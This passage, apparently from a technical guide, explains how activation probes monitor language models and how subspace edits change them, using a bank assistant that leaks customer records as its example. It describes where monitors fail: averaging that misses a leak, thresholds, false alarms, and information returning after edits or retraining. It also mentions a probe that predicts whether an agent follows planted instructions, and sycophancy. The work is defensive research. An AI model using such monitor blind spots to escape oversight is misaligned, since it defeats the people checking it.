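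The score in step 3 depends only on the direction Qw, because w·(Qᵀh) = (Qw)·h, and ignores the other k − 1 dimensions of the subspace. To flag every user within 0.3 of Ana's position in the identity plane, a monitor needs a nonlinear score, such as the distance to that position. The Beam monitor, which is nonlinear, compresses the 5,120 numbers of an activation into 64 and passes them to a small network that keeps a running memory of the conversation. Apart from a rescaling of the activation, it uses a subspace of at most 64 dimensions.

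The way step 4 combines token scores can determine whether the monitor detects a leak. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, and the ten consecutive tokens where the leak happens score 2 while the rest score −2. The average is −1.96, almost the same as it would be without the leak. The maximum is 2, but it is also 2 in a harmless conversation where one stray token scores 2 and the rest score −2. Averaging over every window of ten tokens and keeping the highest result gives 2 for the leak and −1.6 for the stray token.

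Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, saw both failures at Google DeepMind. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful long prompts. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of them but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The probe they selected, which used windows of ten tokens, missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%.

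The threshold in step 5 depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security less than half as heavily as a miss. A bank might choose different weights, since a leaked record can't be taken back and a false alarm may only delay a customer by a few minutes.

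*Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, makes a distinction relevant to step 6. Inline probes can stop the model in the middle of an answer, while asynchronous probes only observe, so their alarms may arrive after Ben has read the record. An inline probe needs a rule for when it fails. The system can "fail open" and let the answer through, or "fail closed" and block it, in which case a broken probe takes the assistant offline.

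### What silence and an alarm can prove

A monitor that relies on correlation depends on new leaks looking like old ones. Mediation supports a stronger inference. Suppose that setting the contents z of a subspace to some value b would prevent a leak on every input. Then no leak occurs on any input where z already equals b, because setting z to b would change nothing. In this strict sense, a value of z other than b is necessary for a leak. Likewise, if setting z to another value a would cause a leak on every input, then that value is sufficient for a leak, and an alarm raised there is never false.

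Under the bank assistant's rule, 3z₁ + 2z₃ − 4 > 0, disclosure is impossible when z₁ is below 2/3, so a monitor can rule it out in Ben's case, where z₁ = 0, without knowing what he asked. A high z₁ doesn't show that disclosure will happen, since z₁ is also 1 when Ana asks about opening hours. The earlier tests for sufficiency don't solve this problem. An alarm is certain to be correct only if the value in the subspace produces the behaviour regardless of what the rest of the activation contains, and few subspaces will meet that condition.

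Experiments also rarely show what happens on every input, because they report averages. Suppose the assistant's average score on a set of leaking prompts is 1, and removing the subspace lowers it to −2. The score may have fallen to −2 on every prompt, stopping all the leaks. Or it may have fallen to −5 on half the prompts and stayed at 1 on the rest. In that case, half the leaks don't depend on the subspace, and a monitor that reads only the subspace could miss all of those.

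The share of leaks that stop is more informative, but it is also an average over the prompts chosen for testing. If removal stops 95% of leaks, the other 5% might all come from customers who write in French, and for those customers the absence of an alarm would be very weak evidence that nothing leaked. Schiffman's name-prediction experiment shows that this is a practical concern, since removing a subspace broke the task on the prompts used to choose the subspace but left some of the ability on new prompts.

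Averaging over prompts weakens alarms in the same way. If every test prompt asks for Ana's record, setting z₁ to 1 causes disclosure every time. But if Ana asks for her record in only 2% of her messages, then in ordinary use the model discloses it in only 2% of the cases where z₁ is 1.

Even so, causal evidence is of some use for monitoring. A probe may read a copy of a variable that the model doesn't use, and such a probe fails when a new kind of input changes only that copy or only the one the model uses. Only an intervention can show in advance whether a probe reads an unused copy.

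Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that no subspace of a model's activations contains information about its future behaviour that isn't already in the text it has read, because the model computes its activations from that text. Formally, I(Y; A | O) = 0, where Y is the behaviour, A the activation and O everything the model has read. An ideal reader of the text could therefore predict the behaviour at least as well as any probe. The probe's advantage is practical, since it uses computation the model has already done to process the text.

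### Detecting identity and detecting a leak

Every conversation has a user, so the model's activations always have a position in the identity plane, and a monitor only has to determine that position. The bank can measure the monitor's accuracy on nearly all its conversations because the login record provides their labels.

A leak happens when the model misidentifies the user, the user asks for a private record, and the model provides it. Each of these is common, but the combination is rare, so the bank may have only a handful of confirmed examples, too few to train a classifier. It could instead train one detector for identity and another for record requests, since examples of both are common, and use a rule to combine their outputs with the login record. It could also choose neurons by their descriptions. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen this way usually detect harmful text better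 than a keyword search does.

An accurate identity detector can still be unreliable at flagging the rare conversations where identity and login don't match. If the detector is right 99% of the time, its output will differ from the login in about 1% of ordinary conversations, and nearly all of those mismatches will be detector errors.

### One leak in ten thousand conversations

Suppose the bank has 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a leak. A monitor detects 95% of the leaks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other conversations.

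| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No leak | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is 0.94%. In general, if a share π of conversations contain a leak, the monitor detects a share r of those, and it raises false alarms in a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly one false alarm in 10,500 harmless conversations. Raising r from 95% to 100% would hardly help.

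The absence of an alarm is more informative here. It lowers the chance that a conversation contains a leak from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000.

Combining variables reduces false alarms. If users ask for a private record in 20,000 of the million conversations, and leaks happen only in those, the monitor can ignore the rest. At the same error rates, it raises 199 false alarms instead of 9,999, and 32% of its alarms are real.

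The calculation assumes one decision per conversation. If a monitor checks n times, and each check has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Gao's example, a 5% chance per check becomes 40% over ten checks. For the bank, a 1% chance per message over ten messages would mean about 96,000 false alarms. Real checks aren't independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 10% of conversations.

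### Good rankings and poor alarms

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC (the AUC of the grammar experiments), which here is the chance that a bad case scores higher than a harmless one. A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 8% of harmless conversations score higher than every leak, and the other 92% score lower than every leak. The AUROC is 0.92. But if the bank can tolerate false alarms in only 5% of harmless conversations, the threshold has to be above every leak's score, so the monitor detects no leaks.

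Gao found a case like this in an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent read a document containing planted instructions, the monitor predicted whether the agent would carry them out. Gao sampled ten attempts at each task. The AUROC over attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of tasks, the monitor caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed 40 such tasks, so the result is only suggestive. On two other datasets, where monitors used both activations and the visible text, the AUROC was 0.96 and 0.94, and the monitors caught 64% and 72% of bad cases at the same 5% setting.

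Setting a threshold also requires enough harmless examples. The simplest rule is to use the highest score among m independent harmless conversations. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the rule fails if all m score below the level that 5% of harmless conversations exceed, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. Keeping this probability under 5% requires an m of at least 59, or at least 299 for the bank's 1% false-alarm rate. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent examples, too few even for a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold.

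These guarantees hold only if the monitor's future inputs resemble the examples. In the experiment with planted instructions, Gao set two other monitors to give false alarms on 10% of tasks, but one gave them on 18.7% and the other on 20.0%.

### Adding a second check

A bank can send alarms to a slower, more careful check instead of blocking the customer at once. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the real leaks it receives and 1% of the false alarms. It then confirms about 86 of the 95 detected leaks and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, which raises the share of alarms that are real from 0.94% to 46%. The second check runs on only about 1% of conversations, so it can use far more time or compute per conversation than the probe. But the system now misses about 14 leaks instead of 5.

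The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both checks wrongly flag the same odd conversations, the second might confirm 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, and only 8% of confirmed alarms would be real. Cunningham and colleagues looked for this problem in Anthropic's system by comparing a probe with two language models they had trained as classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's let fewer harmful answers through than using either alone. For the bank, the login record would be an even better second check.

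Some companies use more than two stages. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the lowest layer of its internal monitoring. The layers above them are, in order, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, an automated investigation and a human response.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

Engineers often assume that a direction that detects a behaviour can also control it. An independent researcher tested this assumption in the 2026 forum post that reported the earlier result on refusals in Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The researcher separated three uses of a direction: detecting the behaviour, steering it, and silencing it by deleting the activation's component along the direction.

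The difference between two groups' average activations can point mostly toward a feature that does not determine the model's behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request if the first coordinate of its activation is positive, and the second coordinate represents how formal the request is. In the researcher's data, harmful requests average (1, 3) and harmless ones average (−1, −3), because the harmful ones happen to be more formal. The difference between the averages points along d = (0.32, 0.95), mostly toward formality.

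- Reading along d separates the two groups, as long as harmful requests stay formal.
- Subtracting 4d from a harmful but casual request at (1, 0) gives (−0.26, −3.79), so the model stops refusing.
- Deleting the component along d from the same request gives (0.9, −0.3), so the model still refuses.

The forum study covers refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. It finds directions in two ways, by taking the difference between average activations and by fitting a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Its main table shows whether deleting each direction reduced the behaviour.

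| Model and behaviour | Difference of averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2, refusal | No | Yes |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | No | No, at three of four checkpoints |

The study reports that steering worked in every case and that detection had an AUROC of at least 0.91. The detection claim is not quite consistent with the table, which lists an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, for the difference of averages in Mistral.

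To remove incidental differences such as formality, the researcher deleted the direction along which activations vary most within each group, then recomputed the difference of averages. In Gemma 2, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.54, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Deleting the old direction had raised refusals by 3 percentage points, while deleting the new one lowered them by 17. In Llama 3, where the original direction already worked, the cosine was at least 0.92.

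The study turns this into a rule, which is to keep the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80, use the corrected one otherwise, and then check that deleting the chosen direction changes the behaviour. In 22 combinations of model, behaviour and checkpoint, the rule found all 17 directions that worked and raised a warning in the other 5 cases. The researcher chose the 0.80 cutoff on the same data and has little confidence that it will transfer to other behaviours.

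The post also claims that only deletion can prove that a direction has a causal role, which is too strong. In the earlier 2a + b example, the model uses a even though removing it doesn't change the answer. Deleting a direction can also have no effect because later layers restore the information. The 5 warnings therefore show that deleting the directions tried did not stop the behaviour, but the model may still have used those directions.

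A companion experiment by the same researcher found that the gap between detection and silencing can also appear when developers fine-tune a model (train it further). The direction still separates the two groups of prompts, but deleting it no longer changes the behaviour. A bank that tracked only the probe's accuracy would miss this change. The post cites a similar concern from Anthropic that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training. A sensible precaution is to repeat both the accuracy and causal tests after every update.

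*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect when a model was about to state something false, but steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's own confidence in its output detected these errors at least about as well as the probe did. The probe's main remaining advantage is that it can warn before the model writes anything, which would also matter for a leak.

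### Error rates and costs in deployed models

Companies began to use probes mainly because they require little computation. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected harmful exchanges about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. In an example from the 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a small separate model with 4 billion parameters.

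In that paper, Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, alongside the model but without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system would have refused 0.05% of all queries. The combined system needed about a fortieth of the computing power required to run a single classifier on everything.

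The paper does not report how many of those refusals were correct, but the false refusal rate is at most 0.05%. At the same rate, the bank would block 500 of the million conversations. Even if those included 95 of the 100 leaks, about four in five blocks would be mistakes.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests. On short prompts, each missed 8.6% of harmful requests. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Gemini, but it flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, compared with Gemini's 0.3%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini gave fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the margins of error are wide. These findings informed the probes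 that Google now runs in Gemini products.

The Beam monitor also had to find where in a long conversation the harm occurs. Alfano and colleagues divided conversations into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled each one. In matched comparisons, a probe trained on these labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained with one label per conversation scored 0.64, although it was slightly better at classifying whole conversations. A bank that labels whole conversations as leaks could therefore get a monitor that roughly identifies the bad conversations but not the point at which to intervene.

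Alfano and colleagues set the final probe and Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the held-out data. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3. It flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in a new test set, but only 0.56% of a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions, so its false-alarm rate depends heavily on the kind of traffic it monitors.

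Timing was less reliable than detection. Among 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alarm came before or during the first harmful passage in 66% and after it in 28%. The remaining 6% had no alarm. An alarm that comes after the harmful passage might be too late to stop a leak.

Running the probe on the same processors as Beam slowed text generation by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the slowdown to 0.6%. The probe also did worse on real conversations than on the artificial ones that made up part of its training data. It detected 92.5% of harmful real conversations and flagged 6.9% of harmless ones, compared with 97.8% and 2.5% for artificial conversations.

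## What changes when a subspace is edited

Editing a subspace changes the model's answers, whereas monitoring it does not, so a bad edit can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it.

### Five kinds of edit

An edit replaces an activation h with a new one, h′. As before, P is the projection onto the subspace, the columns of Q span it, and μ is the average activation.

- Mean ablation, h′ = h − P(h − μ), gives every input the same average contents in the subspace.
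- Setting the coordinates, h′ = (h − Ph) + Qu, replaces the contents with a chosen value u.
- Steering, h′ = h + αv, adds the same vector v, with strength α, to every activation.
- A conditional edit, h′ = h + g(h)(e(h) − h), applies some other edit e only if a monitor fires. Here g(h) is 1 if it fires and 0 otherwise.
- A weight edit, W′ = (I − P)W, changes a table of weights that writes to the residual stream, so that it can no longer write to the subspace.

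In the bank example, the assistant discloses Ana's record if the score 3z₁ + 2z₃ − 4 is above 0. The table shows the scores when Ana asks for the record and when Ben asks while posing as her.

| Edit to the identity plane | Ana | Ben posing as Ana |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.7 |
| Mean ablation | −2 | −2 |
| Setting the coordinates to the logged-in customer's position | 1 | −2 |
| Steering away from Ana's position, α = 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
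| Mean ablation only if the login and the decoded identity differ | 1 | −2 |
| Weight edit | −2 | −2 |

Steering lowers z₁ by 0.3 for everyone without removing any information, so it works like a stricter threshold and has the same weakness. When Ana writes from a borrowed phone and the model represents her at (0.8, 0), her score falls from 0.4 to −0.5.

The weight edit is permanent and needs no extra software while the model runs. If developers apply it to everything that writes to the residual stream, including the table that turns tokens into vectors, the effect is the same as setting the stream's component in the subspace to zero at every layer and token. Editing a single layer isn't enough, because the other layers still write to the subspace. Zero can be an unusual value, though. If a coordinate normally lies between 4 and 6, replacing it with its average of 5 will probably disturb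 later layers less than replacing it with 0.

A conditional edit is applied only to conversations that the monitor flags, so it can't damage the rest. The bank's monitor flagged 95 of 100 leaks and 9,999 of 999,900 harmless conversations. If an edit spoils 5% of the harmless conversations it touches, it would spoil about 50,000 when applied to every conversation, but about 500 when applied only to flagged ones. However, a conditional edit can't stop the five leaks that the monitor missed.

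### Linear erasure and its guarantee

Mean ablation removes whatever the subspace contains, including information that has nothing to do with the target. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula, least-squares concept erasure, that makes the smallest change after which no linear classifier can use the target concept. For a yes-or-no concept, let c be the list of covariances between each coordinate of the activation and the concept's label, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the edit is

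h′ = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

The fraction is a linear estimate of the concept, and the edit subtracts that estimate along c. Suppose z is 1 if the user owns the account and −1 otherwise, n is 1 if the user writes formally and −1 otherwise, and the two are independent. Let the activation h be (z + n, n). Only the first coordinate varies with z, so c = (1, 0). Mean ablation of that coordinate leaves (0, n). In LEACE, the fraction is h₁ − h₂ = z, so the edit leaves (n, n). Both edits remove z, but LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that is due to formality, which it estimates from the second coordinate.

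After the edit, the covariance between the activation and the label is zero, so for a yes-or-no concept, the yes and no groups have the same average activation. A linear classifier's average output is then also the same for both groups. The usual training losses are convex, so spreading outputs around their average can't lower the expected loss. A classifier that ignores the activation and always gives the average output therefore does at least as well.

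*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not extend to ranking, because a linear score can have the same average in two groups and still rank most members of one above the other. Suppose every stranger scores 0, nine out of ten owners score 1, and the tenth scores −9. Both groups average 0, yet a threshold of 0.5 identifies nine out of ten owners without flagging any strangers.

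Nonlinear computations can also use information that remains after an edit. In the bank example, the coordinates of the user's position u and the record owner's position s have the same averages for matches and mismatches. The covariance c is therefore zero and LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer can still detect a match from the product u·s.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that later layers can recover information after a linear edit. They trained DINOv2, a vision model, to tell land birds from water birds on images where the background always matched the bird, and used LEACE to erase linear information about the background at layer 9. A new linear probe at that layer scored an AUROC of 0.59 for the background, close to chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked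 again. LEACE had made the average activations for land and water equal, but the activations still varied in different directions around those averages, and later layers can turn such a difference back into a linear signal. The model kept training with the edit in place, which can strengthen this recovery, so a model edited after training might recover less.

### Information outside the subspace

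Redundancy is one reason why removing a subspace may not remove the information it encodes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) measured how much can remain. They examined an earlier proposal to improve mathematical reasoning in many languages by suppressing the part of the activations that depends on the language. Using 7,500 problems in eleven languages, they found the ten directions that separate the languages' average activations. They removed these directions from the activations for 250 other problems, then tried to identify the language with two linear probes, one trained on unedited activations and the other on edited ones.

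| Model | Old probe, language directions removed | Old probe, most variable directions removed | New probe, language directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |

A new probe identifies the language perfectly after the edit, where guessing would be right about 9% of the time, so the old probe's failure does not show that the edit removed the language. Punglia and colleagues also removed the ten directions along which activations vary most, which they found without using language labels, and this lowered the old probe's accuracy about as much. Even after they removed 100 dimensions fitted to translation differences, a new probe was right at least 99.7% of the time.

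This may be partly because the edit was fitted on one set of problems and tested on another. Removing all the differences between the language averages makes them equal on the first set, so LEACE's guarantee would hold there. But the averages can still differ on other problems, and a new probe can use those differences. The same could happen to a bank that fits an edit to last year's conversations and applies it to this year's.

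Subtracting only half of the projection, h′ = h − 0.5Ph, is weaker still, because it only halves the activation's component in the subspace, which a later layer can undo by doubling that component.

Punglia and colleagues then tried 37 versions of the edit while Qwen2.5-7B solved problems. Most versions suppressed the language part in layers 10 to 19 and amplified it in layers 20 to 27. They counted how many answers were correct, how many were in the language of the question, and how many were both.

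| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

Of the 37 edits, the one that produced the most correct answers also made the model abandon the requested language in about a fifth of its responses. With this edit, the model answered correctly in the requested language less often than the unedited model did. The best edit on this combined measure used a single direction and gained 1.6 percentage points.

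### Edits that spread to other behaviours

If two behaviours use the same dimensions, an edit to one will probably affect the other. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), using five categories of request that models tend to refuse: harmful acts, copyright violations, sexual content, deception, and breaches of a platform's policies. They recorded activations for each request twice, once after an instruction to comply and once after an instruction to follow safety policies. For each category, they defined the subspace by the two main directions in which the differences between the paired recordings varied.

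Sharma and colleagues then removed one subspace at a time and measured the change in the log-odds of "refuse" over "comply". A change of 4 multiplies or divides the odds by about 55.

| Model | Same category | Other categories, average | Most affected other category | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

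An edit aimed at one category affected the others more than 90% as much as it affected its target, and usually affected at least one of them more. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces had a tiny effect, so the effect depends on which two dimensions are removed.

However, the five categories are all forms of refusal, and the paired instructions in each contrast complying with refusing. Each subspace therefore probably contains the model's general decision to refuse, and removing that decision would affect all five categories. When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions most closely tied to the decision, the subspaces still overlapped by 0.27 to 0.67 on average, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Random subspaces overlap by about 0.0005. So the categories share more than the decision to refuse, but the table does not show that an edit to refusal would affect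 something as different as arithmetic.

Removing the subspace for one behaviour often affected a second behaviour more than the reverse edit did. In Gemma 2, removing the deception subspace strongly affected sexual content and harmful acts, but removing the subspace for either of those had little effect on deception. Large effects occurred mainly where two subspaces overlapped and the removed one was also close to the decision directions, although this pattern was weak in the Mistral models.

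Removing more dimensions made the edit less precise. At one layer of Gemma 2, removing two dimensions instead of one raised the average effect on the target from 2.1 to 4.3, and the effect on other categories from 1.2 to 3.8. Removing a third raised the effect on other categories to 5.1 but left the effect on the target almost unchanged, at 4.2.

As a possible remedy, Sharma and colleagues split two overlapping subspaces into the directions they share and the directions private to each. Removing the shared directions changed both categories, while removing private ones often had a more specific effect. This helps only if a behaviour depends on its private directions. If the bank's assistant relied on z₁ alone to tell customers apart for both greetings and disclosure, no choice of directions could change one behaviour without changing the other.

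Features that look separate can also have mixed effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and found most features predicted only one concept. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they took the feature that tracked it best and set it to five times its highest normal strength. If the feature has strength f and direction d, setting it to a new strength s changes the activation h to h′ = h + (s − f)d.

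The ratio of the effect on the intended value to the summed effects on all values of the other concepts averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. On average, then, the combined side effects were always larger than the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine unrelated values, so a ratio of 0.5 means that each moved about a quarter as much as the target, on average. Some features had much higher ratios, up to 1.29. Steering at five times the normal maximum is also a very strong edit, and gentler steering might have fewer side effects.

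Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and found that the effects added up. Predictions from the separate effects explained at least 98% of the variation in the combined ones. But features can have additive effects without being selective. Suppose one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, and another raises past tense by 3. Using both raises past tense by exactly 4, but the first feature still changes the tense as well as the sentiment. Neither accurate detection nor the absence of interactions rules out side effects, so an engineer has to measure how an edit affects other behaviours.

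### Information that returns from earlier tokens

An edit at one token does not change the activations at earlier tokens, so later layers can use those activations to undo the edit. Suppose Ana gives her name at the start of a conversation and the software sets z₁ to 0 at the last token, in one layer. If every later layer attends to the name and moves z₁ halfway towards 1, z₁ reaches 0.5 after one layer and 0.75 after two, which is above the 2/3 needed for disclosure.

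In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of a user, called a persona, and asked what the user would choose. When they changed only the user's appetite for risk, the models' predictions of unrelated choices also changed, such as whether the user would prefer a bright or a muted phone case. Ren and colleagues designed an edit to remove this spillover but keep the effect on decisions about risk.

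Their edit was h′ = h − P(h − h₀), where h₀ is the activation at the same position when the prompt gives no information about the user. They applied it to every token from the question to the answer, in every layer from 65% of the model's depth to the end. These layers could still read the persona, but the edit removed the component again after each layer. In Qwen3-32B, replacing the entire activations at these tokens earlier, between 45% and 65% of the depth, removed only 2% of the spillover, because the information about the user had not yet reached those tokens.

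The table shows the results for five models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with a rating scale from 1 to 7. Each edit removed four dimensions.

| Directions removed | Spillover removed | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| The main directions in which the persona changed the activations | 97–103% | 7–29% |
| Directions for the spillover, perpendicular to those for the intended effect | 56–86% | 91–99% |
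| Random directions | At most 1% | At least 97% |

The second row shows one of the better results for a targeted edit. To find the directions to edit, Ren and colleagues first removed the four main directions in which the persona changed activations on questions about risk, then looked for the spillover in what was left.

Editing the same subspaces worked much less well when the models had to choose between two options, removing only 13% to 31% of the spillover. Ren and colleagues fitted new subspaces to these questions, but in five models this lowered the spillover by at most 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their explanation is that every rating uses the same direction, from low to high, whereas the options differ from one question to the next, so no fixed subspace fits them all.

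Ren and colleagues also tried to stop the rereading by preventing the tokens of the options and the question from attending to the sentence about risk. This reduced the spillover in two-way choices by 72% to 88%, but the models also rely on that sentence for decisions about risk. When only the 20% of attention heads (the components that read from other tokens) that contributed most were blocked, the average spillover fell from 0.328 to 0.096, but only 52% of the intended effect remained. When all the heads were blocked, 3% of the intended effect remained. The bank would face a similar trade-off if its assistant used Ana's name both to greet her and to decide whether to disclose her record.

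### Further training

Developers often continue to train a model after they have edited it. Fel and colleagues worked out what happens if training continues while a projection keeps removing the same subspace. In their simplest model, an encoder W turns an input x into an activation, the edit removes part of it, and an output layer w reads the rest:

output = wᵀ(I − P)Wx.

One entry of x, call it x_u, is information that the developers don't want the model to use. Let δ be the error, the output minus the right answer, and let W_u be the column of W that encodes x_u. With a squared-error loss, training changes this column at the rate

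−(I − P)w · E[δx_u],

where E is the average over the training data. The change lies entirely outside the removed subspace. The old encoding stays where it was, and a new one grows along a direction that the output layer already reads.

For example, suppose the right answer is x_c + 0.5x_u, where the model may use x_c but not x_u, and the two inputs are independent with variance 1. The activation is (x_c, x_u), the output layer is (1, 0.5), and the edit removes the second coordinate. The output is then x_c, so the error δ is −0.5x_u and the average of δx_u is −0.5. The rate of change is (0.5, 0), so training starts adding x_u to the first coordinate. After one step of size 0.1, that coordinate holds x_c + 0.05x_u. With more training, it approaches a multiple of x_c + 0.5x_u, and the model gives the same answers as before the edit.

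In general, a model can learn to use the removed information again if

- the information still reaches the layers before the edit
- using it would lower the training loss
- training can change those layers
- the layers after the edit read some direction outside the removed subspace.

All of these hold if the bank removes the identity plane and then trains the assistant on conversations where the right answer depends on who the customer is. Training it to explain mortgage rates would create no such pressure, because knowing the customer's identity doesn't help with that task. Freezing the layers before the edit also prevents the new encoding. When Fel and colleagues did this with the bird classifier, removing the background direction worked nearly as well as training on images where birds and backgrounds were unrelated.

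Finding the new direction and removing it as well can make things worse. In the example, the first coordinate now holds both x_c and x_u, so removing it destroys the information the model is supposed to use. Fel and colleagues saw this in a slightly larger artificial network with nonlinear layers, where they repeatedly updated the projection during training. When the updates were 20 or more steps apart, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between them. Removing that encoding reduced accuracy to about 50%, although 65% was possible without the unwanted information.

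When the edited subspace was updated at least every 10 steps, linear probes detected almost none of the unwanted information. The network had learned to store it as a product with the permitted information, and a nonlinear probe recovered it almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Accuracy after a new linear removal was still 80%, close to the maximum of 80.6%. A developer who relied on linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the edit had worked. These results come from one run of a toy network, so the exact update intervals won't carry over to language models.

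A developer who trains an edited model can check for both kinds of return. A new linear probe at the same layer detects a new direction. A nonlinear probe detects a product, and a linear probe one or two layers later may also detect it after the model has decoded it.

### Controls for an edit

A random control should match the real edit in the number of dimensions, the layers and the tokens, because removing even random directions can change a model's behaviour. In Ren and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 4 31B, removing four random directions in every layer of the band eliminated 85% of the spillover and reversed the intended effect. Any edit of that size damaged the model, so they did not count results from such edits as evidence. Even a random control that leaves the model undamaged can be too easy to outperform, so researchers should also compare the edit with removing the directions along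 which activations vary most, as Schiffman did for name prediction and Punglia and colleagues did for language.

Tests on unrelated tasks can reveal damage that the target measure does not detect. Ren and colleagues used 60 two-option questions on general knowledge, simple logic, following a format, and unrelated personality traits. They checked whether accuracy held up and whether the answers began to depend on the order of the options or shifted in other ways. The edit that had kept at least 91% of the intended effect met all five of their criteria in only one of five models, though two others each failed only one criterion. For the bank, suitable tests would check whether Ana can still get her own record and whether the assistant still explains fees correctly.

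Researchers should also choose an edit on one set of prompts and score it on another. If 37 useless edits each had a random error of one percentage point, the best would look about two points better than no edit. Punglia and colleagues picked their best edit on the same 250 problems they used to score it, and say its gain of 1.6 points needs confirmation on new problems. Ren and colleagues fitted their subspaces on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, then repeated the procedure on four new models. In the three models where the random control was clean, the edit removed 59% to 70% of the spillover and kept 86% to 99% of the intended effect.

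An edit also has to beat simpler methods. Punglia and colleagues left each maths problem in its original language but gave the worked examples in English. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.8 points without an edit, although most answers were then in the wrong language. For GLM-Z1, they added an explicit request to answer in the language of the problem. Accuracy rose from 70.8% with the original prompts to 74.6%, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 94.5% to 97.0%.

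Prompting doesn't always prevent spillover. When Ren and colleagues told models that the user had no preference about colour or sound, between 38% and 76% of the test cases still showed it. Stating a definite preference reduced this to at most 3.6%, but gave the user a preference they didn't have.

Fine-tuning can also use an internal direction without deleting it. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on pairs of better and worse answers, which normally makes it more sycophantic. A language model judge classified fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and filtering the data reduced the problem only slightly. They then added a penalty on how much the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed near its level before the training, and the model kept nearly all the training's benefits. A new linear probe could still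 detect sycophancy perfectly, so the information remained available to a monitor.

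## Experiments on models that disclose private information

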